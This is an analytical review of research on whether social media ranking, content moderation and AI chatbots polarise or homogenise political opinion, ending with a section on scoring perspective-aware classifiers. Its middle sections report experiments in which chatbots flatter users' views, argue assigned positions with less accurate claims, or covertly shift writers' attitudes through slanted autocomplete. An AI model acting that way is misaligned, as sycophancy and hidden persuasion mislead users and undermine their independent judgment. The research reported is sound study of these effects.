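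The statistical evidence is modest. The polarisation index was one of ten main outcomes, and even if none of the feeds had any effect, ten independent outcomes would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result below the 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The feeds had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, the two outcomes most closely related to polarisation. The team's summary, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, also reports no effects on survey questions asked inside the feed, whereas in the X experiment the effects measured in the feed were slightly larger than those measured later.

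On the other hand, all five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, and the experiment could change feeds only on desktop computers, although people do most of their browsing on phones. Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts a larger effect if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, because people who feel less hostile share less hostile material and politicians would adapt to what the feed promotes. That is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it.

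Only two of the five feeds had a significant effect individually: the one that favoured constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). The news result matters for interpreting the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, because if language models mainly prefer news, their choices won't necessarily polarise people and might even reduce polarisation. Much depends on the kind of news, since the experiment used reputable outlets and the simulation used posts by ordinary accounts.

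Participants with altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly because of the feeds with added news and posts that defied stereotypes. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A company that ranked posts this way would not necessarily lose much of its audience, though it might annoy some users.

### When a feed leans to one side

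Both experiments changed how hostile or constructive a feed was, but the best evidence on the effect of a political lean comes from X's algorithm before Grok took over the ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks of summer 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and that of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%.

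Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the average share of Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, that they put first was 4.7 percentage points higher than among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Affective polarisation didn't change, and neither did the political views of people who switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had already led these users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

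The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to establish that the parties reacted differently. If they did, the feed increased the distance between the parties' positions without making them dislike each other more. In the earlier example of homogenisation, the groups grew closer because everyone moved a tenth of the way towards a model's position. Suppose instead that the groups stand at 2 and 8, the feed leans towards 9, and only the second group moves a tenth of the way. That group ends up at 8.1, and the gap grows from 6 to 6.1. A source with one viewpoint can therefore increase ideological polarisation if it mainly persuades people who already lean its way.

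Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation when researchers switched users to chronological feeds, limited reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources. The explanation involving followed accounts may apply to the chronological feeds. The changes may also have altered the amount of hostile content much less precisely than a language model can. Large changes to a feed don't reliably change attitudes, so showing that an AI system selects different posts doesn't show that it polarises people.

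### What disappears when a platform removes toxic posts

The ranking experiment on X left every post available to users who scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed nothing, citing possible concerns about censorship. Moderation that removes toxic posts can change what people discuss, even if a classifier detects toxicity perfectly, because some subjects provoke more toxic language than others.

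Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this change in a sample of 5 million political tweets by Americans. They used an encoder that gives tweets with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. They then removed tweets that Google's Perspective tool rated as toxic and compared the collection before and after. Their measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, combines changes in the average and the spread. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

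(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²) + ½ ln[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2σ₁σ₂].

The first part is zero if the average stays the same, and the second is zero if the spread does.

Removing tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8, a common cutoff, reduced the sample by 3% and produced a distance of about 0.07. Removing the same number of tweets at random produced almost no distance. To interpret the 0.07 figure, Habibi and colleagues sorted the tweets into 67 topics and found that removing four topics at random, which made up 6% of the tweets, had about the same effect.

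This comparison makes the change sound more drastic than it is, because removing toxic tweets doesn't eliminate any topic. Even in the most affected topic, insults against political figures, only about a tenth of the tweets were above the cutoff. Tweets about racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement were also among the most affected. About 96% of the distance came from a narrower spread, so the remaining tweets were more alike. This is a homogenisation of posts rather than of people's opinions. The measure can't show which side of an argument lost more posts. If a classifier flags some groups' harmless posts more often, as in the audits of moderation tools, those groups' views will make up an even smaller share of the remaining posts.

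Platforms could rewrite toxic posts instead of removing them. Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase tweets with toxicity scores above 0.5, which lowered their average score from 0.71 to 0.26. Rephrasing the tweets changed the collection less than removing them did. This advantage was small for the most toxic tweets, which often contained little besides insults, and grew as the cutoff fell. It also varied by topic and was limited where toxic language was central to the discussion.

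Rewriting can remove an opinion or leave a hateful one in place. In one of the paper's examples, a tweet accuses the Prophet Muhammad of several crimes, and the new version says only that people have described him "in various ways, including controversial ones". Another tweet sarcastically thanks the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" to Jews and then curses them. The new version replaces the curse with "I have strong feelings about this topic" but keeps the thanks and a hashtag referring to Hitler, so the antisemitism is still plain. The average similarity of 0.97 between original and rewritten tweets is therefore less reassuring than it looks, especially since Habibi and colleagues warn that features common to all texts strongly affect such scores. Readers might also react differently to a polite version of a hostile view, and the analysis didn't include any readers.

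### How users might respond to moderation

People who expect moderation may change what they write. Bao and Liu (2025) use an economic model in *Spiral of Silence* to show how even a neutral rule could then favour the larger political group. In the model, the platform removes only toxic posts, whichever side they come from. Each remaining post has less competition and so reaches more readers, which encourages people who expect a friendly response to post more and discourages those who expect a hostile one.

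The response depends on α, the weight from 0 to 1 that readers give to a post's politics as opposed to its tone. With Bao and Liu's assumptions, a reader likes a civil post from their own side with probability 1/2 and dislikes it with probability 1/4. For a civil post from the other side, these become (1 − α)/2 and (1 + 2α)/4. If a dislike hurts an author as much as a like pleases them, and a share *s* of readers belongs to the other side, the average response to a civil post is worth

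1/4 − *s*α.

Suppose 60% of users belong to group A and 40% to group B, and α is 0.5. For an author in A, the other side makes up 40% of readers, so the response is worth 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.05. For an author in B, it is worth 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.05. The extra reach from moderation magnifies both values, so civil members of A post more and civil members of B post less. With this split, moderation has opposite effects on the two groups when α is between about 0.42 and 0.63. Below that range it encourages both groups, and above it discourages both.

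The result depends on how much authors mind being disliked. If a dislike counts for half as much as a like, members of B withdraw only when α is above 0.83, and members of A never do. Bao and Liu didn't test the model on data, so it is unclear where real platforms fall. Recommending posts mainly to sympathetic readers would protect B's authors from hostility but also narrow their audience.

The model describes a more one-sided supply of posts, not rising hostility. Affective polarisation enters the model through α, which stays fixed whatever the platform does. If group B's posts became scarce, members of A might grow more hostile to B or might think about it less, and the model can't be used to predict which.

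Users may write more or less toxic posts depending on what they see. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, describes an experiment that used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), 742 users took part. Users for whom the extension hid toxic content spent less time on the platforms, and their own posts were less toxic. Removing hostile posts might therefore lead users to write fewer of them, but it would also reduce engagement somewhat.

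People who write less toxic posts don't necessarily feel warmer towards their political opponents. A later trial, *Social Media Toxicity and Political Attitudes* (registered by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), hides toxic posts and comments to study political attitudes more directly. Its registration gave an end date of June 2025 but no results.

Even if that trial produced a clear result, it would not measure the resentment that real removals might cause. When an extension hides a post from a participant, the post's author isn't notified and the author's supporters have nothing to protest.

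## Whether talking to AI models pushes people apart or together

Suppose two groups average 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale of opinion, and both start talking to AI models. Whether the groups end up closer together depends on how each responds to the models and on whether the models give both groups the same answers.

| | First group | Second group | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
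| Both move a tenth of the way to a model at 60 | 33 | 69 | 36 | 51 |
| The first group rejects that model and moves 3 points away | 27 | 69 | 42 | 48 |
| Models flatter each group, which moves a tenth of the way to its own end of the scale | 27 | 73 | 46 | 50 |

The average opinion rises by a point when the groups come together, and it doesn't change when flattery drives them furthest apart. An experiment that reports only the average change therefore can't show whether a chatbot polarises people. Researchers also have to compare how opinions changed among people who started on different sides.

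### Chatbots and summaries that take a side

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether people reject a chatbot whose political bias opposes their own views. They gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants gave their opinions on obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. Conservatives tend to support some of these topics, such as covenant marriage, and liberals others, such as multifamily housing.

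The table shows how opinions changed compared with those of people who used the neutral chatbot. Positive numbers are conservative shifts. The units are log-odds, so 0.98 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high.

| Topic and participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-backed topics, Democrats | −0.85 | +0.98 |
| Conservative-backed topics, Republicans | −0.79 | +0.19 (not significant) |
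| Liberal-backed topics, Democrats | +0.01 (not significant) | +1.44 |
| Liberal-backed topics, Republicans | +0.20 (not significant) | +1.42 |

Neither party moved away from the opposing chatbot's position. On conservative-backed topics, the liberal chatbot moved Republicans to the left about as much as Democrats, and the conservative chatbot moved Democrats to the right on both kinds of topic. Where a chatbot had a clear effect on both parties, it moved them by similar amounts, which would leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. Where a chatbot had no clear effect, participants probably had little room to move further. For example, even the neutral chatbot shifted both parties to the left on the liberal-backed topics.

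The same people also played a mayor dividing a budget between four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut the share going to education and welfare by 8.4 percentage points, and Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised it by the same amount. The chatbots influenced participants who noticed the bias as much as those who didn't, but had slightly less influence on people who reported knowing more about AI.

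Few people have a firm opinion about covenant marriage to defend. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to ordinary politics. They had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike and the student protests of 1968, either in text from Wikipedia or in summaries by GPT-4o. Readers then answered questions about issues such as strikes and the use of school curricula to promote social justice, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

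GPT-4o's default summaries were factually accurate but left readers 0.10 points more liberal than Wikipedia did. The shift was small and wasn't significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Shu and colleagues also tested deliberately slanted summaries, which are more useful for studying polarisation. A liberal slant moved liberals 0.21 points to the left, moderates 0.18 and conservatives 0.19, so it hardly changed the distance between them. A conservative slant moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right but had no detectable effect on liberals. If that difference is real, the conservative summaries widened the gap without causing a backlash, because they persuaded only readers who already leaned right. X's older feed algorithm may have had a similar effect on Republicans.

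People may be less defensive with a machine than with a political opponent. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people considered AI sources less biased and less intent on persuading them than human ones. It also cites a Twitter experiment in which recommending accounts from the other side made users less willing to talk to an opponent. But these AI experiments paid people to keep reading or chatting. At home, someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics can close it, and these experiments would not detect that.

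### Writing assistants and deliberate persuasion

A writing assistant can influence people who never ask for its opinion. In an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

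Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Their autocomplete tool suggested text that favoured one side of questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved about half a point towards the tool's position on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept its suggestions. Participants were generally unaware of the change. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, explaining the bias before or after the task didn't reduce the shift.

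If everyone used the same slanted tool, their attitudes would converge on its position, as in the second row of the opening table. But the half-point figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the people who disagreed most with the tool moved as far as the others.

The largest persuasion trials have the same limitation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved towards the model's position by 8.6 to 11.8 points with the two versions of GPT-4o, 10.5 with GPT-4.5 and 9.1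 with Grok-3.

If two groups of equal size start at 30 and 70, an average upward shift of 10 points could leave them closer together, further apart or the same distance apart. If both groups move up by 10, the gap stays at 40. If only the lower group moves up, by 20, the gap halves to 20. If only the upper group moves up, by 20, the gap grows to 60.

These trials are more informative about what persuades people. Prompts that told models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. A chatbot therefore doesn't need to know much about its users to influence them, which makes it more plausible that it could move them all in the same direction. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

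A month after people talked to GPT-4o, the average change in their opinions was still between 36% and 42% of its initial size. This doesn't show how much ordinary chatbots change opinions, since few users ask for nine minutes of determined argument. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), models that favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by default moved voters towards Biden on average after five exchanges, so a chatbot can have an effect without instructions to campaign.

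### Chatbots that agree with the user

Flattery is the most direct way for chatbots to drive people apart, and experiments support part of this mechanism. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, gives the details:

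- 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to affirm the user's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.
- 1,019 people did the same with GPT-5, on abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.
- 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, in versions that either supplied facts or simply agreed or disagreed.

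Affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while questioning ones made them less so. People preferred the affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the questioning ones highly biased. Most of the effect on attitudes came from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from being validated. Removing the compliments but leaving the selective facts might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it less polarising.

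More extreme attitudes don't always widen the gap between parties. An affirming chatbot reinforces the person's own opinion, so it would push a Republican who supports gun control further towards gun control. That increases disagreement among Republicans and brings this one closer to Democrats. The gap between the parties grows only because most people agree with their own party.

It is also uncertain how closely everyday chatbots resemble the affirming versions. Audits such as *AI Pandering* and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) find that answers vary with the user's politics, but the Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory found only a slight change in real accounts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers some evidence from outside politics. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary GPT model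 had much the same effect as one told to supply examples that fitted the user's guess. People's confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, a small increase that varied widely between people. Political conversations might go differently because, unlike a number rule, they can involve people's identities.

### Talking to an artificial opponent

Several experiments from 2026 have chatbots play the opposing side and measure how people feel about their opponents, which the persuasion trials don't measure. The experiments also show how quickly the benefits fade.

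Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans. The first measured how much people dislike talking to political opponents by offering them a choice between three minutes with an opponent and some time thinking about their own death. People considered three minutes with a human opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death. With a chatbot in the opponent's role, the figure fell to 5.1 minutes.

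In the second study, 500 people spent ten minutes asking a chatbot how the other party thinks about the environment. Their warmth towards that party rose by 4.3 points out of 100, but the study had no control group. The third study, of 679 Democrats, had two. Democrats who talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with about 17 for those who discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In the fourth study, 67% of people who had talked to an artificial opponent about immigration then chose to talk to a real opponent rather than think about death, compared with 61% of the control group.

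The chatbots achieved this while exaggerating the differences between the parties. Lira Luttges and colleagues scored environmental attitudes from 1 to 5 and found that real Democrats averaged 4.15 and real Republicans 3.73, a gap of about 0.4 points. The chatbots playing them scored 4.58 and 3.08, a gap of 1.5. Talking to the chatbot still improved Democrats' estimates of what Republicans think, because they had started with an even more exaggerated picture. Republicans already had a fairly accurate view of Democrats and learned less. A chatbot that caricatured a group people already understood well could presumably make their beliefs about that group less accurate.

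The fifth study followed 1,104 Democrats for a week. Immediately after the conversation, they felt 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than a control group did. A week later, the difference was 0.05 and no longer significant. Combining this study with the third left an effect of 0.12, mostly among the strongest partisans.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's stated party and its opinions independently. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The model claimed to belong to the user's party or to the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the user. Kim and colleagues then measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap that had averaged 47.5 points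 beforehand.

| Chatbot's role | Warmth gap, compared with an agreeing member of the user's own party |
|---|---|
| Opponent who agrees | −5.3 points |
| Member of the user's own party who disagrees | −3.1 points |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.0 points |

The agreeing opponent reduced polarisation mainly by making people warmer towards the other party. The disagreeing ally made them cooler towards their own party, which also counts as less polarisation but is a less attractive way to achieve it. The effect of the disagreeing opponent disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. None of the conversations noticeably changed people's positions on the issue, so feelings about the other side can improve without the disagreement narrowing.

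People in the comparison group talked to a chatbot that shared their party and opinions. Such a chatbot is close to a sycophantic one and may have increased polarisation. If it did, some of the apparent improvement in the other groups was only the absence of that harm. A control group that discussed something other than politics would have helped to distinguish this from a real reduction in polarisation.

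At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered another survey, and the differences in warmth had gone. The only lasting effect was that people who had argued with a chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue. By contrast, more than a third of the opinion change in the British persuasion trials remained after a month. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that changes in opinion last longer than changes in feeling, but a single friendly conversation isn't enough to keep people warm towards their opponents. The studies also don't show what happens after months of regular use. People found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so they might not seek them out.

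### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looks for effects outside experiments. It analyses millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It measures each comment's politics by how often the comment uses words and phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in the 2021 Congressional Record.

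Liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical author from the middle of their own side into its most extreme 30%. Over the same period, comments became less toxic, by about enough to move the median comment into the least toxic fifth.

Wang and colleagues attribute the first change to sycophancy. Comments that showed signs of AI assistance were more likely to echo the post they answered. This softened disagreement between opponents, but it reinforced agreement within each side more strongly. The shift was also concentrated among occasional commenters, whose writing showed the most signs of AI use after ChatGPT appeared.

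These results match the flattery row of the opening table, except that flattery in the table changes what people think, whereas on Reddit it may have changed only what they posted. Measured slant could also increase without any change in opinion if ChatGPT helped people write in the more formal language of politicians, which contains more of the phrases that count as partisan.

Nobody can tell for certain which comments involved AI. Wang and colleagues inferred it from clues such as length, passive verbs and how predictable the wording was. They also ran tests to rule out the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on the platform as explanations for the fall in toxicity. But toxicity fell even in comments that appeared to be written by humans. The researchers suggest that AI-assisted politeness spread to other users, though something else may have made the forum more civil at the same time.

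### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

In March 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch published "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". He argues, as quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), that some media, such as the printing press and TikTok, widen the range of publishers and amplify radical voices, while others, such as early television, favour elites and experts. He places chatbots in the second group and expects them to steer people from extreme positions towards moderate views that experts would support.

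Chatbots may polarise people less than social media does. Social media feeds compete for attention, which angry posts attract, whereas chatbots answer questions, and their developers have commercial and legal reasons to avoid wild claims. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* summarises Burn-Murdoch's finding that the major models cluster around mainstream interpretations of political and social issues. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite research in which short conversations with a model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

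To estimate the effect on opinion, Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate people, based on data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. James Rosen-Birch describes and criticises the method in UnHerd (2026). Half of the simulated users received opinions drawn from the survey and half did not. They discussed political subjects with the main chatbots, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new position as

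0.8 × the user's original position + 0.2 × the chatbot's answer.

Applying this formula to users at 30 and 70 shows what it can detect:

| Chatbot's answers to the two users | New positions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 36 and 68 | 32 |
| 45 and 65 | 33 and 69 | 36 |
| 30 and 70 | 30 and 70 | 40 |
| 20 and 80 | 28 and 72 | 44 |

The gap shrinks whenever the chatbot gives opposing users answers that are closer together than their own views, so the method does test whether this happens. Rosen-Birch's complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is only partly fair, because a simulated user who expresses an opinion gives the chatbot a chance to agree with it. If it did agree, the answers would move apart.

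However, the formula is based on an assumption about how people react, not on measurements. Every user moves towards the chatbot's answer, and none can reject it. In the third row, the chatbot agrees exactly with each user and nobody moves, but Rathje and colleagues found that affirming chatbots made real people more extreme.

The 20% weight is also doubtful. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch took it from the British persuasion trials, which don't support a general shift of that size. A 10-point shift would move someone who started 50 points from the model's position a fifth of the way towards it, so 20% isn't absurd for a chatbot told to persuade. But an ordinary answer is probably less persuasive, and only about 40% of the effect lasted a month. If the 20% weight shrank to 40% of its size, it would be 8%, and a model at 60 would narrow the gap from 40 to 36.8.

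Burn-Murdoch's conclusion could still be right. Most chatbots share a default that is not far from the centre, and the experiments with slanted chatbots and summaries found that people often follow a model that disagrees with them. Whether this moderates opinion in practice depends mainly on how closely chatbots keep to that default when users reveal their own views. "Expert-aligned" also means less on contested questions than on factual ones, because experts can correct a mistake about vaccine safety but have no special authority on how to weigh privacy against inclusion in a women's restroom.

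### Choosing a chatbot to match one's politics

A shared default can bring people together only if they use the same or similar models. If the group at 30 used a model at 20 and the group at 70 used a model at 80, and each moved a tenth of the way towards its model, they would end up at 29 and 71, widening the gap from 40 to 42. The experiment by Fisher and colleagues suggests that real people would react like this. Compared with those who used a neutral chatbot, Democrats who used a liberal one moved left on conservative-backed topics, and Republicans who used a conservative one moved right on liberal-backed topics.

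Surveys so far show little sign of such sorting in the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February and found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, use chatbots. EMI Research Solutions' *Who Knows Generative AI?* reports that 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans are familiar with ChatGPT, although this comes from a survey company's blog.

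Overlap in which chatbots Americans use limits how far they can be sorted by party into different ones. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. Since 49% of adults use any chatbot, about nine in ten users use ChatGPT. The brand figures add up to 116%, so the average user has tried more than two. Grok is the chatbot most likely to attract conservatives, but even if all its users were Republicans or leaned Republican, they would be only about 18% of that group, which makes up 45% of adults.

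The available alternatives also differ less than their marketing suggests. Brookings found that new models on conservative social networks were dividing the market but performed unevenly. Even Grok and Gab's Arya leaned left overall in the Washington Post's test, so someone who switched to either for a conservative assistant might be disappointed. That could change quickly if a company trained a reliably partisan model.

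Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes to AI are diverging faster than their use of it. In a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties had not differed meaningfully. If attitudes kept diverging, one party might consult chatbots much more than the other, and only that party's views would move towards the models' default.

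Many people don't consult AI models about politics at all. In a September 2025 survey, Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, 53% said they never did. Before the midterms, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 60% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 68% of independents were very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics makes up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, and that only 3% of those political conversations end in advice. With so little use, even a chatbot that strongly influenced each political conversation would have a limited effect on the country. These figures miss people who use an assistant to write about a political subject but don't think of it as a source of information.

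People may not need to choose different chatbots to suit their politics if one chatbot adapts to each of them. The participants who preferred affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased would have no reason to look for a partisan alternative. Nearly everyone could then use ChatGPT but get different answers from it, and market shares would not show the division.

### When opinions become too alike

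Convergence can do harm even when it reduces polarisation. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards a model at 60 on an opinion scale, someone at 55 moves by half a point and someone at 5 moves by 5.5. People with unusual views therefore change the most. Some of those views are mistaken, but others come from experience that most people lack, or later turn out to be right. If the model is wrong, it most strongly influences the people who were furthest from its error.

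Evidence of homogenisation comes mainly from studies of writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people who wrote with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, produced texts more alike in wording and content. In another experiment, people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the ideas varied less across the group because the model had suggested similar ones to different users.

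Similarity between essays doesn't prove that their writers think alike, but the autocomplete experiments make the connection more plausible because people's stated attitudes changed along with their text. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that one biased model could sway a whole population if enough people wrote with it. A one-session experiment can't show whether that would happen, because it depends on whether the small shifts accumulate or fade between uses. If each use permanently closed a tenth of the remaining gap, the gap of 40 would fall to about 19 after seven uses (40 × 0.9⁷), but it would stay at 40 if people returned to their old views each time.

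*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) studies this kind of repeated influence mathematically, but for language rather than opinions. Writers adapt to a shared assistant, which may in turn learn from what they write. Depending on the assumptions, the writers either converge on one norm or each settle on their own style. Opinions might behave similarly, since family, religion and work give people lasting reasons to return to their own views.

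Homogenisation and polarisation can also increase together. If assistants echo the prevailing view in each political community, as they may have done on Reddit, members of each side could become more alike while the two sides move apart. A researcher who measured only the overall variety of opinion might miss this, because the growing distance between the sides would hide the shrinking variety within each.

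## Whether perspective-aware models do better

Supporters of perspective-aware models expect them to represent outvoted annotators better than a model trained on majority labels does. Researchers test this by comparing the models' predictions with human labels. The results depend heavily on the scoring method and the baseline model.

### Scoring a model of disagreement

Accuracy is the share of texts for which a model's most probable label matches the reference label, usually a majority vote. Macro-F1 gives each category equal weight, so a model that never detects a rare category scores badly even if its accuracy is high. Both measures consider only which label comes out on top. Suppose that 60% of annotators call a post hateful:

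| Model's probability of "hateful" | Matches the majority label? | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 0 |
| 95% | Yes | 0.14 |
| 40% | No | 0.03 |

The first two predictions score the same on accuracy, although only the first reflects the disagreement. The third counts as a mistake, although 40% is much closer to the annotators' split than 95% is. A model that described every division of opinion perfectly would score no higher on accuracy than one that always exaggerated the majority.

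Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole distributions. If *P* is the annotators' distribution, *Q* is the model's and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over the categories. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all.

Even a perfect model would not score zero, because a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the population. If 26% of a population finds a post hateful and five people label it, a prediction of 26% will differ from the panel's split by about 16 percentage points on average.

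A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. But if they define "right" by the majority label, this measure can reward a model that fails to reflect disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that divides people 60/40. A model with 100% confidence in the majority label has no calibration error, while one that correctly predicts 60% has an error of 40 points.

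None of these measures shows whose views a model gets wrong. Finding that out requires calculating the error for each annotator, such as the share of that person's labels that the model fails to predict. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a model that always answers "not hateful" matches 74% of all the labels but only 10% of B's.

### Gains over baselines that learned nothing

In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato and colleagues trained two encoders, RoBERTa-large and BERT-large, on soft labels. They compared these models with models trained on majority labels and with ensembles in which one classifier per annotator votes. The table gives accuracy followed by macro-F1, both out of 100.

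| Texts and encoder | Majority labels | Ensemble | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab hate speech, RoBERTa | 91.5 / 48.6 | 91.5 / 47.8 | 91.7 / 72.3 |
| Gab hate speech, BERT | 91.5 / 47.8 | 91.5 / 47.8 | 92.2 / 71.0 |
| Abuse of chatbots, RoBERTa | 83.0 / 61.2 | 82.1 / 45.1 | 85.1 / 49.0 |
| Abuse of chatbots, BERT | 82.1 / 45.1 | 82.1 / 45.1 | 78.9 / 57.7 |
| Irony, RoBERTa | 79.1 / 66.8 | 78.2 / 59.9 | 74.4 / 69.4 |
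| Irony, BERT | 70.9 / 56.8 | 77.3 / 48.0 | 74.2 / 61.0 |
| Stance of news articles, RoBERTa | 46.8 / 45.6 | 59.0 / 59.2 | 58.3 / 61.1 |
| Stance of news articles, BERT | 38.8 / 39.2 | 43.2 / 43.3 | 38.8 / 45.2 |

Soft labels gave the best macro-F1 in seven of the eight comparisons, with by far the largest gains on Gab. But the Gab baselines had learned almost nothing. If 91.49% of the majority labels are "not hateful", a classifier that always predicts "not hateful" has an accuracy of 91.49% and a macro-F1 of about 47.8, the average of an F1 of 95.6 for "not hateful" and 0 for "hateful". Both ensembles have these scores, and BERT trained on majority labels is within a few hundredths of a point of them. RoBERTa trained on majority labels did slightly better, but its scores imply that it detected only about 1% of the hateful posts.

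RoBERTa trained on soft labels did learn to recognise hate. Judging from its scores, it caught about 47% of the hateful posts, and about half of the posts it flagged were hateful. Soft labels may therefore help a model learn a rare category, but that is a different benefit from representing minority views. The comparison also can't show whether the baselines failed because of hard labels or some other training choice.

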